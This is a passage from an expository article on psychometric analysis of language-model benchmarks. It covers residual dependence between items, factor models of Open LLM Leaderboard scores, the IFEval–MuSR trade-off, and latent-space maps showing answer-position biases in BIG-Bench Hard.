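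When "Yes" is the correct answer to two items, a language model that leans towards "Yes" gets both right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and one that leans towards "No" gets both right 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The average is 41%, but the Rasch model predicts 25%, so the covariance of the residuals is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. Each residual has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. When the two items have opposite answers, every language model gets both right 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), which gives a covariance of −0.16 and a correlation of −0.64.

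| Pairs of items | Number of pairs | Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 20 | +0.64 |
| Opposite correct answers | 25 | −0.64 |
| All pairs | 45 | −0.07 on average |

The average is close to zero even though every pair is strongly dependent. With 1,000 items, again split evenly, the average would be −0.0006. The share of pairs above 0.2 is a better indicator of the dependence, since it would be 44% with ten items and almost 50% with 1,000.

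### Modification indices

Factor models usually fix the covariance between the residuals of any two items at zero. A modification index estimates how much better the model would fit if the analyst freed one of these covariances, meaning that the data could determine its value. The analyst doesn't need to refit the model for each pair:

1. Fit the factor model with all residual covariances fixed at zero.
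2. For one pair of items, calculate the slope of the log-likelihood, which is how fast the fit would improve as the covariance moved away from zero.
3. Calculate the information, which is how sharply the log-likelihood curves at that point, after allowing for changes in the other parameters.
4. Combine the two:

modification index = slope² / information

expected parameter change = slope / information

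If the true covariance is zero, the index exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The expected parameter change estimates the covariance, and dividing it by the residual standard deviations turns it into a correlation. The value is positive when the two items are more closely related than the factors imply and negative when they are less closely related.

The index depends heavily on sample size. In the simplest case, where the other parameters don't need to change, if two residuals correlate at r across N language models, the slope is Nr and the information is N. The index is then Nr² and the expected change is r. A correlation of 0.05 gives an index of 1 with 400 language models and 10 with 4,000. The association is equally weak in both samples but statistically significant only in the larger one, so analysts should look at the expected change as well as the index.

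Analysts also have to allow for the number of tests. Sixty items form 1,770 pairs, and about 89 of these would exceed 3.84 by chance.

The calculation is an application of the Lagrange multiplier test, also called the score test, which can test other constraints too. For example, an analyst can use it to check whether a question from one benchmark should also load on another benchmark's factor. In *A comparison of item-fit statistics for the three-parameter logistic model*, Glas and Suarez Falcon studied a version that tests local independence in an item response model with a guessing floor.

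A large index shows that a pair's residual covariance is not zero, but it doesn't identify the cause. Hardy and colleagues demonstrate this with a trait that the analyst has left out. If the trait has variance s² and affects two items with strengths k₁ and k₂, it adds k₁k₂s² to their residual covariance. In the yes-or-no example, the trait is the preference, which equals +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". Its strength is +0.4 on items with the answer "Yes" and −0.4 on the others. The covariance is therefore 0.16 for two items with the same answer and −0.16 for two items with different answers, as before. Two items can thus have a large index even if their content is not similar.

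### Q3 in five benchmarks

Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for the question banks of their adaptive testing system, ATLAS, which treats each benchmark as a measure of one ability.

| Benchmark | Average Q3 | Adjusted Q3 that 1% of pairs exceed | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
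| ARC | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

They conclude that local independence "holds reasonably well" at the level of the benchmark, and that the few dependent pairs probably share a template or a topic. They base this partly on the averages, which are weak evidence because estimating θ keeps the average near zero anyway. The shares in the last two columns are better evidence, because they rule out dependence as widespread as the yes-or-no pattern, which would put nearly half of all pairs above 0.20.

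Dependence in 1% of pairs can still be substantial. If the 1% applies to the whole HellaSwag bank of 5,600 questions, each question's residuals correlate above 0.20 with those of 56 other questions on average.

A threshold of 0.20 can also miss a second ability. If the residuals of half the questions loaded 0.4 on that ability, every pair of them would correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is below the threshold, even though half the benchmark would be measuring something besides θ.

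### Dependence across six benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues calculated modification indices for the six structures they fitted to the second Open LLM Leaderboard and averaged the expected parameter changes over 400 random subsets of questions. Residual dependence remained under every structure, even the best-fitting ones. Questions from different benchmarks were generally more closely related than the structures implied. The clearest exception was IFEval and MuSR, whose questions were less closely related than implied.

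They also tested how much the fit depends on the benchmark labels. In each subset, they randomly reassigned the questions to benchmarks, keeping the number per benchmark the same, and refitted the structures.

| Structure | RMSEA, true labels | RMSEA, random labels | CFI, true labels | CFI, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| One factor | 0.059 | same | 0.76 | same |
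| Hierarchical | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlated factors | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The fit remains fairly strong with random labels when measured by RMSEA, for which analysts have traditionally accepted values up to 0.06. No structure fits well by CFI, for which the usual standard is 0.95, even with the true labels. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the labels only partly explain which questions go together once the general factor is removed, and that shared abilities or quirks of the testing procedure link questions with different labels.

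This conclusion is plausible, but the random labels are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Most of the fit comes from the general factor, which doesn't use the labels. The bifactor structure improves on the one-factor CFI by 0.083 with the true labels and by 0.037 with random ones, so more than half of the improvement depends on the real benchmarks. The correlated bifactor structure loses much less fit when the labels are random, but it can partly reconstruct the real benchmarks. Each random group's factor can load mainly on the IFEval questions in that group, and correlations between the factors can then link the IFEval questions across groups. A good fit with random labels may therefore reflect the real benchmarks as well as patterns that cross them.

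### Whether the two studies conflict

Li and colleagues consider local independence a reasonable approximation, while Hardy and colleagues regard its violation as a threat to using benchmarks as measuring instruments. Several differences between the studies help to explain this:

| | Li and colleagues | Hardy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Five from the first leaderboard, each analysed alone | All six from the second, analysed together |
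| Questions | Excluded if nearly every language model was right, or if success barely correlated with the total score | No filter for quality |
| Statistical model | One ability with a guessing floor | Six structures with one to seven factors |
| Statistic | Correlation of residuals from right-or-wrong answers | Estimated correlation on a continuous scale behind the answers |
| Evidence of dependence | Share of pairs above a threshold | Average leftover association, with significance tests |

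Li and colleagues analyzed each benchmark separately, so they could not have found dependence between questions from different benchmarks, such as IFEval and MuSR. Their filter may also have removed some dependent questions, since a question that has little in common with the benchmark as a whole may still have a lot in common with a few other questions.

The two statistics also have different scales. Suppose two questions have a residual correlation of 0.30 on the continuous scale. If a language model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly, the correlation between the right-or-wrong answers is only 0.19. If the chance is 10%, it is about 0.13. So an association that Hardy and colleagues would record as 0.30 could fall below Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.20.

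The findings are compatible. Most pairs of questions within a benchmark are at most weakly associated after accounting for θ, but across benchmarks, weak associations add up to a pattern that none of the six structures fully captures. Li and colleagues' result is good enough for predicting answers within a benchmark, as ATLAS does, but it doesn't establish that θ is the only ability the questions share.

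### Effects on standard errors and on θ

The usual standard error treats every answer as new evidence. If the questions come in groups of m, and residuals within a group correlate at r, the variance of the ability estimate is larger than reported by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose a test of 100 questions has a reported standard error of 0.2. If the questions form 20 groups of five, each about a single passage, and residuals within a group correlate at 0.3, the true variance is 2.2 times the reported variance. The true standard error is then about 0.3, and the 100 questions give about as much information as 45 independent ones.

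Even a small share of dependent pairs can make the reported standard error too small. A test of 100 questions has 4,950 pairs, so 1% is about 50 pairs, enough for every question to have a near-duplicate. If the residuals of each such pair correlate at 0.5, the real standard error is 22% larger than reported. This may be one reason ATLAS's estimates on some benchmarks were further from the full-bank θ than their standard errors suggested.

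Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to residual dependence. A program that counts a near-duplicate question as new evidence will stop the test too early. Dependence can also inflate discrimination estimates, because a question with many near-duplicates correlates strongly with the rest of the pool. Adaptive programs tend to select questions with high discrimination, so they may select these near-duplicates more often.

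Christensen and colleagues warn that dependence can inflate reliability and cause problems for construct validity. When analysts split a benchmark into random halves, many near-duplicate questions end up in opposite halves. The halves then agree partly because they contain nearly the same questions.

Dependence can also change what θ measures. In the yes-or-no example, the Rasch model gave every language model the same θ, which did not reflect the preference. A two-parameter model could be more misleading. It would fit the data better by giving high discriminations to the items with the answer "Yes" and discriminations near zero to the others. Language models that favour "Yes" would then receive high abilities, although their overall accuracy is no better than that of the other models.

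### Duplicates, missing abilities and related models

Near-duplicate questions are the simplest source of dependence, and deleting one of each pair removes it. But two questions can be highly correlated without being duplicates. The breast cancer questionnaire's developers reviewed its most dependent pairs and decided that numbness at rest and numbness during activity were related but distinct symptoms.

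An ability or tendency missing from the statistical model affects many questions at once. Adding a factor may help, but deleting a few pairs of questions will not. The extra factor might be a skill, such as following formatting instructions, or a bias towards certain answer options. The statistics look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the questions and answers to tell which it is.

Related language models can make questions appear dependent even when the questions have nothing in common. If a base model happens to answer two unrelated questions correctly, its fine-tuned versions often will too, and the analysis counts the same coincidence many times.

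In the earlier example, a leaderboard has 40 versions of each of 100 base models. If the residuals of versions of the same base correlate at 0.5 on each question, chance correlations between unrelated questions have a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.016 for independent entries. About 55% of unrelated pairs would then be significant at the 5% level in a test that assumes independent entries. Few unrelated pairs would reach a Q3 of 0.2, but if the versions were exact copies, about 2% would, which is similar to the highest share that Li and colleagues found.

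Hardy and colleagues account for related entries in their other analyses, but not in the one where they found residual dependence. Drawing new subsets of questions doesn't fix this, because the same related entries answer every subset. Some of the dependence may therefore come from model families. Repeating the analysis with one entry per base model would show how much.

### The need for item-level data

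These checks on individual questions can't be done with benchmark averages. In the yes-or-no example, every language model has an expected score of 50%, so the averages don't reveal the preference. If "Yes" were correct for 60% of the questions, language models that lean towards "Yes" would average 58% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%) and the others 42%. Anyone who saw only the averages would mistake this gap for a difference in ability.

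For this reason, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should publish results for each question. Their example is MMLU, where average scores have risen over time. The averages alone cannot show whether language models have become more capable, whether they saw the questions in training, or whether most of the questions have become too easy to distinguish between models. They compare publishing only an average with reporting the mean mark on an exam without any evidence that its questions work.

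Analysts need a table of right and wrong answers to find residual dependence, and they also need the text of the questions, the answer key, the responses and the test conditions to explain it. Jiang and colleagues have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect such data. If only average scores are available, analysts can still look for dependence between whole benchmarks, but not among the questions inside them.

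## What residual correlations between benchmarks show

Federiakin used average scores to look for dependence between whole benchmarks in both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. He found several pairs that were either more or less closely related than a general factor implied. He suggests that such pairs may reveal how language models represent the world, perhaps differently from people. The correlations have simpler possible explanations, including how the leaderboard tested the models.

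### How Federiakin found the correlations

He first fitted one factor to the six benchmark scores. He then used modification indices to choose the residual correlation that would most improve the fit, added it, refitted the model and repeated the process.

He decided against adding more factors. Choosing them would require a theory of the abilities behind the benchmarks, and the loadings were so high that the extra factors would correlate almost perfectly with one another.

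| | Version 1 | Version 2, raw scores | Version 2, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 3,792 | 1,543 | 1,543 |
| RMSEA with one factor (lower is better) | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.092 |
| Residual correlations added | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| RMSEA afterwards | 0.209 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| CFI afterwards (higher is better) | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

In version 1, Federiakin allowed a correlation between the residuals of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (−0.56) and another between those of MMLU and GSM8K (0.40). The RMSEA stayed far above 0.08, his limit for an acceptable fit. He stopped when adding a third correlation, between WinoGrande and ARC, gave ARC a negative residual variance, which is impossible.

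ARC's loading in version 1 was 0.997, so the factor was almost the same as the ARC score. In version 2, BBH loaded at 0.98 with raw scores and 0.97 with corrected ones, and MMLU-Pro loaded at 0.95 with both. Federiakin thinks that BBH and MMLU-Pro come closest to general intelligence because they contain many kinds of task. This variety can't fully explain the high loadings, since ARC contains only grade-school science. Because BBH and MMLU-Pro load so highly, the residual correlations in version 2 roughly describe whether, among models with similar scores on those two benchmarks, those that do better on one benchmark also do better on another.

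### Negative residuals and positive correlations

Federiakin takes the figure of −0.56 to mean that a model that does well on HellaSwag might do worse on TruthfulQA. His own estimates imply that the scores rise together. In his factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is

correlation = λ₁λ₂ + r√(v₁v₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the loadings, v₁ and v₂ are the shares of variance that the factor leaves unexplained, and r is the residual correlation. For HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, this is

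0.934 × 0.656 − 0.564 × √(0.127 × 0.570) = 0.61 − 0.15 = 0.46

Models that do well on HellaSwag tend to do well on TruthfulQA too, though the correlation is weaker than the factor alone would produce.

The same applies to IFEval (instruction following) and MuSR (reasoning about long narratives). Their residual correlation is negative in version 2, but the implied correlation between their scores is about 0.25, so Federiakin overstates the result when he says that models tend to excel at one or the other but not both.

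### Raw and corrected scores

The correction for guessing changes the scores on four benchmarks in version 2. It leaves IFEval and MATH unchanged, because models write out their answers to those instead of choosing from a list.

| Pair | Residual correlation, raw | Residual correlation, corrected | How models answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.22 | 0.10 | Both multiple choice |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.16 | −0.11 | One written, one multiple choice |
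| IFEval and GPQA | −0.21 | – | One written, one multiple choice |
| MATH and MMLU-Pro | 0.21 | – | One written, one multiple choice |
| IFEval and MATH | 0.12 | – | Both written |
| BBH and MuSR | – | 0.23 | Both multiple choice |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | – | 0.18 | Both multiple choice |

A dash means that Federiakin did not add that correlation, so the factor model fixed it at zero, although the true value may not be zero. Only two of the seven pairs appear in both analyses, even though both use the same language models and answers.

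One reason is that he converts each score p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to zero, and the correction moves GPQA's chance score from 25% to zero. The table shows how this changes a gap of three percentage points.

| GPQA scores | Gap in logits, raw | Gap in logits, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 26% and 29% | 0.15 | 1.43 |
| 36% and 39% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

With corrected scores, a three-point gap just above chance counts about five times as much as the same gap ten points higher. Hugging Face noted when it introduced version 2 that most models scored close to chance on GPQA, so many of these magnified gaps are probably due to luck. The factor leaves 29% of GPQA's variance unexplained with raw scores and 60% with corrected ones.

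Federiakin concludes instead that the correction suppressed random noise, because reliability rose from 0.579 to 0.789. But his formula gives the reliability of a plain sum of the six logit scores. MATH strongly influences that sum because most of its scores are close to zero, where logits vary widely. In the raw analysis, about four-fifths of the sum's variation that isn't due to the factor comes from MATH. The correction spreads out the scores on the other benchmarks, which makes MATH less dominant and raises the reliability. The factor scores he uses for ranking give most of the weight to BBH and MMLU-Pro. His estimates imply that these scores have a reliability above 0.95 in both analyses.

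### Explanations chosen afterwards

Federiakin offers an explanation for each pair:

- MMLU and GSM8K both contain mathematics, as do MMLU-Pro and MATH.
- GPQA and MMLU-Pro both require models to retrieve knowledge.
- BBH and MuSR both require several steps of reasoning.
- IFEval and MATH both require models to handle technical language such as LaTeX, a system for typesetting equations.
- The vaguely defined common sense in HellaSwag may conflict with the factual accuracy that TruthfulQA rewards.

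Most of these are plausible, but he chose the pairs because they improved the fit and explained them afterwards. His explanation for GPQA and MuSR changes between the two analyses. With raw scores, he suggests that expert knowledge requires a model to keep track of a lot of context, but with corrected scores, he suggests that GPQA questions sometimes need several steps of reasoning. He also describes GPQA as a test of expert knowledge in one place and of "broad or general knowledge" in another.

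The good final fit doesn't support the explanations either, because it would be equally good if they were wrong. Six benchmarks have 21 variances and covariances, and a one-factor model uses 12 parameters to reproduce them. That leaves nine ways the model could fail to fit the data, and each added correlation removes one.

A difference in answer format accounts for most of the same results. In the two analyses of version 2, eight of the nine residual correlations fit the pattern of being positive between benchmarks with the same format and negative between benchmarks with different formats. The exception is the correlation between MATH and MMLU-Pro, and a natural explanation is that both test mathematics. According to Hugging Face's documentation, GPQA and MuSR are the only multiple-choice benchmarks in version 2 that give models no worked examples first, and answers to MATH must fit a very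 specific output format. A model that follows formatting instructions well could therefore score higher on both MATH and IFEval.

This explanation also came after the results were known, and the eight matches are not independent because the two analyses use the same models. Its advantage is that researchers can test it by changing the format of the questions while keeping their content. Federiakin acknowledges that the benchmarks in version 2 use different prompting methods and that standardising them could change the results.

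Some models had probably trained on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which may also have affected the version 1 results. Training on TruthfulQA would raise a model's score there above what its other scores imply, but it would produce the negative correlation with HellaSwag only if it also lowered HellaSwag scores relative to the factor. It is easier to check whether shared mathematics links MMLU and GSM8K. If it does, removing the mathematics questions from MMLU should weaken their residual correlation.

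### Residuals as evidence of world models

Federiakin's larger proposal is to infer a language model's world model from its answers. By "world model" he means a system's internal picture of the inputs it might receive and how they relate to one another. Researchers can study a model's parameters directly, but he considers this immensely complex. Psychologists use factor analysis to find out which kinds of behaviour belong together in people, and he argues that it could do the same for language models, which learn from human text but may organise what they learn differently. A residual correlation between two apparently unrelated benchmarks might then indicate a connection that people don't make.

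He is most interested in the corrected scores from version 2, whose residual correlations he found harder to interpret than those from the raw scores. He suggests this may be because the benchmarks are vaguely defined or because the models' world models differ greatly from ours. He writes that the lack of clear construct definitions "significantly limits" what anyone can learn from these dependencies, and he recommends designing benchmarks with clearer interpretations. If nobody can say what MuSR measures, a surprising correlation with it may only show that someone had the wrong expectations of the benchmark.

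Some problems would remain even with clear definitions. Five of the seven pairs appear in only one of the two analyses, so they depend on how the analyst adjusts the scores after the test, and a model's representation of the world can't depend on that. Federiakin also has no results from people on the same benchmarks, so he can compare the correlations only with what seems natural to him. A large group of people might produce some of the same correlations.

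Correlations across models also depend on how the models differ. If every language model connected two topics in the same unusual way, the connection would be part of all their world models, but it would produce no correlation because it would not make some models better than others at both topics. Residual correlations could at most reveal connections that are stronger in some models than in others.

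Federiakin also recognises that factor analysis assumes the same loadings for every language model, although models with different designs and training may have different world models. He suggests using mixture models to find groups of language models with different loadings, and analysing individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Both suggestions would make the proposal easier to test, especially if researchers predicted which tasks should go together before looking at new data.

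### The trade-off between IFEval and MuSR

The negative residual correlation between IFEval and MuSR has the most support, because it appears with both kinds of score and in Hardy and colleagues' analysis of individual questions. Their data came from the same leaderboard, so their result confirms the pattern with another method but not with a separate set of models.

The correlation of −0.11 is weak, since one benchmark's residual accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other's. It is also less certain because some of the models are related. If the 1,543 entries came from 100 base models, with residuals as closely related as in the earlier example, −0.11 would be only about two standard deviations from zero.

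Federiakin suggests two causes. Developers may optimise some models for strict compliance and short answers, and others for open-ended reasoning. Alternatively, IFEval may reward concise answers while MuSR requires a model to explore the problem in a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

The leaderboard's scoring method counts against the second cause. In *Small models on MUSR benchmark*, a member of the leaderboard's staff explained that a model's answer on MuSR was the option to which it gave the highest probability, so models couldn't write out their reasoning. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that asking models to reason step by step lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models, but that effect can't explain results on a test without written reasoning.

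Hardy and colleagues favour the explanation that training methods that improve instruction-following may slightly impair flexible reasoning. The table gives some of their estimates for the benchmark-specific factors. Each row shows the difference associated with one characteristic when the others are equal.

| Characteristic of the entry | IFEval factor | MuSR factor | GPQA factor |
|---|---|---|---|
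| Uses a chat template | +1.82 | −1.03 | −0.66 |
| Tuned for chat | −0.84 | +0.52 | +0.42 |
| Pretrained only | −0.86 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Given further pretraining | −1.05 | +0.72 | +0.06 |
| Tuned for a specific domain | −0.80 | +0.39 | +0.20 |
| Merged from other models | −0.79 | +0.41 | +0.24 |

In every row, the IFEval factor moves in the opposite direction to the other two. This matches Federiakin's raw analysis, where IFEval's residuals correlated negatively with those of MuSR and GPQA. Hardy and colleagues describe a small negative effect of model size on the MuSR factor, but their results table gives +0.04 with a reliability of 0.07, which is effectively no effect.

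The chat template complicates the training explanation. The template is part of how the leaderboard gives the test, and it surrounds each question with the markers that a chat model expects around a user's message. Its use also usually indicates that a model has had instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses. Once the template is taken into account, chat-tuned and pretrained models have almost the same IFEval factor, −0.84 and −0.86. The template may indicate instruction tuning better than contributors' labels do, or it may itself help models on IFEval and make multiple-choice questions harder for them.

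Either effect could produce the correlation even if the two skills don't conflict within any group of models. Suppose half the entries use a template that raises their IFEval residuals by one standard deviation and lowers their MuSR residuals by half a standard deviation. If the two residuals are uncorrelated within each half, their correlation across all the entries will be −0.11, the same as in the corrected data.

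Comparisons of a model before and after training give mixed results. Hugging Face found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA after correction for guessing, compared with 19.67 for the pretrained version. This is consistent with instruction tuning lowering the score, though a difference in templates could also have contributed. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning that made instruction-tuned models more conversational. Their IFEval scores fell but their MuSR scores changed little, so losing some ability to follow instructions did not bring a gain on MuSR. In *ReasonIF* (2025), researchers trained a model to follow instructions while it reasoned. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy, measured on a different task from MuSR, fell slightly from 0.77 to 0.73.

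### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could take several base models that score well above chance on MuSR and give copies of each one different amounts of instruction tuning. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) used a similar design, with nine strengths of tuning from none to full, to test instruction following and learning from examples in the prompt. Researchers would train some copies on short answers and others on long ones. They would test every copy on IFEval and MuSR, with and without a chat template. On MuSR, each copy would answer once by choosing the most probable option and once in writing, after reasoning.

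| Explanation | Expected result on MuSR |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning impairs reasoning | Scores fall as tuning gets stronger, with or without the template and in both answer formats |
| Training on short answers impairs reasoning | Scores fall mainly in the copies that trained on short answers |
| The template interferes with choosing an option | Scores fall when researchers add the template, but written answers change little |
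| Developers who favour instruction following happen to produce models that are weaker on MuSR | Scores do not fall consistently within any base model |

More than one of these could be true, and the design would show how much each contributes. If stronger tuning lowered MuSR scores under all conditions, researchers would still need a second test of narrative reasoning to find out whether the loss extends beyond MuSR.

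## What residual patterns between individual questions show

Researchers can find out which questions produce a residual pattern by using the latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places language models and questions together on a map. *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (Jeon, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for human tests. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and found that questions close together on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes".

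### The latent space item response model

The method adds a distance to the Rasch model. The formula is simplest in log-odds, or logits, where 0 stands for a 50% chance:

logit P(correct) = θ + β − distance(language model, item)

Here β is the item's easiness, and the distance is measured in a straight line between the language model's point and the item's point on a two-dimensional map. A computer estimates the points, θ and β together by searching for values that make the observed answers probable.

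Suppose language models A and B both have θ = 2, and an item has β = 0. The Rasch model gives both an 88% chance of success. If A lies 0.5 units from the item, its log-odds are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, or an 82% chance. If B lies 3 units away, its log-odds are −1, or a 27% chance. On another item closer to B, B could have the better chance. The two-parameter model doesn't allow such reversals, because a higher θ means a better chance on every item.

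In a constructed example from Jeon and colleagues, 50 students solve only three algebra questions and another 50 solve only three equally hard geometry questions. Every student has three right answers, so the Rasch model gives them all the same ability estimate. The map places each group near the questions it solved and far from the others. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the map would place the "Yes" and "No" items about 4.4 units apart, with each language model near the items that match its preference.

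The predictions depend only on the distances on the map. Rotating, flipping or shifting the map leaves every distance unchanged, so the axes have no meaning. An analyst can rotate the map until an axis runs through a group of items and name the axis after them, but the name comes from the analyst's reading of the items.

Jeon and colleagues call the result an interaction map rather than a map of ability because it shows only departures from what θ and β predict. Being near the algebra questions rather than the geometry questions does not make a language model better or worse. Position still affects how to interpret θ, because average performance depends on θ minus the average distance to the questions. A language model far from most questions therefore needs a higher θ to reach the same accuracy as one closer to them.

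### Skills and habits on the same map

A cluster of questions can reflect a skill or a habit of answering. Jeon and colleagues mapped how 418 school students answered 24 questions about deductive reasoning, and the questions separated most clearly by type of inference. Given the rule "if it rains, the street gets wet", for example, rain means that the street gets wet, but a wet street doesn't show whether it rained. Some children did well on the second kind of question but badly on the first, which is simpler.

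Jeon and colleagues suggest that these children were moving to a higher stage of reasoning and made mistakes on simple problems by overgeneralising. But a habit of answering "nothing follows" would produce the same pattern, because "nothing follows" is the correct answer to every question of the second kind. The map doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Correct answers in BIG-Bench Hard

Luo and colleagues fitted the map using only whether 1,348 language models answered 5,761 BBH items from the second Open LLM Leaderboard correctly. They then marked each item's task and correct answer on the map. In Navigation, a task about whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, the items formed two separate clusters, one with the 145 items whose answer is "No" and the other with the 105 items whose answer is "Yes".

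To measure this pattern, they took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They compared this share with the average share after shuffling the answers within each task 200 times:

alignment = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

An alignment of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 means that all the neighbours have the same correct answer. In Navigation, the share expected by chance is about 51%, so an observed share of 98% would give an alignment of 0.96.

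| Correct answer | Items | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 |
| A letter | 4,074 | 0.37 |
| A number | 250 | 0.14 |

The pattern is strongest on the quarter of items that have only two possible answers. A lean towards one answer helps on half of these items and hurts on the other half. On items with lettered options, a lean towards A helps when A is correct, but the harm is spread across the items where any other letter is correct.

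Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, has some extreme cases:

| Language model | "Yes" items right | "No" items right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51.2% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 91.6% |

Luo and colleagues had no record of which answers the models chose, but each question had only two options, so a wrong answer to a "No" item must have been "Yes". BgGPT therefore chose "Yes" all 250 times, and Hebrew-Gemma always chose "No". We can't tell from either result whether the model can solve the puzzles. The test set-up may not have suited BgGPT, which has 27 billion parameters but got only 29% of all BBH items right, while two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters got 44%.

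Those two Mistral models differ in a similar way on items with lettered answer options. On Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to names, they got 109 and 113 of 250 items right. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

### Option labels and option text

How researchers collect the answers could affect these patterns. Luo and colleagues therefore tested 18 open-weight language models on 2,399 items from BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR in three ways. For the question "Which animal is a mammal?", the correct option looks like this:

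| Method | Option in the prompt | Answer whose probability counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text scoring without labels | bottlenose dolphin | bottlenose dolphin |
| Text scoring with labels | (B) bottlenose dolphin | bottlenose dolphin |
| Label scoring | (B) bottlenose dolphin | (B) |

Switching from text scoring to label scoring, with the same labelled prompt, raised the alignment by 0.063 among 17 of the 18 language models (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). Including the eighteenth, a small model that scored near chance, raised the difference to 0.091. Printing labels while still scoring the text changed the alignment little.

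Text scoring can also introduce bias. A longer text tends to have a lower total probability, because every extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Luo and colleagues did not correct for length, so text scoring may favour short options. Their alignment measure would mostly fail to detect this bias, because it uses only the position or label of the correct option.

They also reassigned the labels while keeping the options' wording and order the same. In 43,182 pairs of choices, the language models kept the same option in 57%, the same label in 19%, and neither in 24%. A random choice among four options would keep the same label 25% of the time, so a preference for certain labels doesn't fully explain the choices. The 57% combines choices based on content with choices based on position, because a model that always picks the first option would also count as keeping its option.

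### Response sets in people and language models

Psychologists call such tendencies response sets. Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* describes them as habits or temporary inclinations that change a person's answers when the form of a question changes but its content does not. For example, some people tend to answer "true" on true-false exams when they are unsure, so two people with the same knowledge can get different scores.

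The form of the answers matters for people too. Knight found in *Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test* that the tendency almost disappeared without the labels for the answer categories. Braun (2025) found in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that turning questions into a yes-or-no format significantly changed language models' answers in English, German and Polish.

A response set can hide an ability. Suppose a test has equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" items, all with difficulty 0, and a language model with an ability of 2 gets 88% of each kind right. Then suppose it also has a lean towards "Yes" worth 3 logits:

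| | "Yes" items | "No" items | Accuracy | Rasch estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 88% | 88% | 88% | 2.0 |
| Lean towards "Yes" | 99% | 27% | 63% | 0.5 |

The language model is as good as before at telling the two kinds of item apart, but its ability estimate has dropped by 1.5.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-or-no questions in 12 open-weight language models. Their correction averages each option's log-probability over 100 questions, with each option correct equally often, and subtracts that average from the option's log-probability on all other questions. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of reading comprehension questions from 59% to 88% without further training. On four-option questions from MMLU, it changed the model's accuracy by less than one point.

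A language model's tendency to favour an answer such as "No" is not a stable trait. Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one language model to another in the same family, and counted the transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement. Only 10% of transfers between models succeeded, compared with 10% between prompts and 22% between datasets. The tendency depends on the language model, the questions and the prompt together, so it would be misleading to describe a language model as generally inclined to say "No".

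Worked examples in the prompt can also influence which option a language model chooses. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested 13 language models on 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four options, one of them randomly marked as correct. Guessing should give 25%, but every model averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95%. In most of these tests, the correct answer was in the same position in the question as in the five worked examples, and the models followed this pattern. Replacing the option letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the answer lowered typical accuracy by 12.5 to 52 points. The leaderboard's BBH questions also come with worked examples, which may have contributed to some of the preferences on the map.

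### Leaving the answer-related part out of a score

Luo and colleagues next added a term for the correct answer to their formula:

logit P(correct) = θ + β − distance + δ

The answer effect, δ, is how much better or worse a language model does on items with a particular correct answer. BBH has 41 different correct answers, so every language model gets 41 values of δ. Including these effects reduced the alignment from 0.96 to 0.37 for Yes/No items and from 0.89 to 0.05 for True/False items. A second version, with separate effects for the same answer in different tasks (123 in all), reduced the alignments further, to 0.11 and 0.04.

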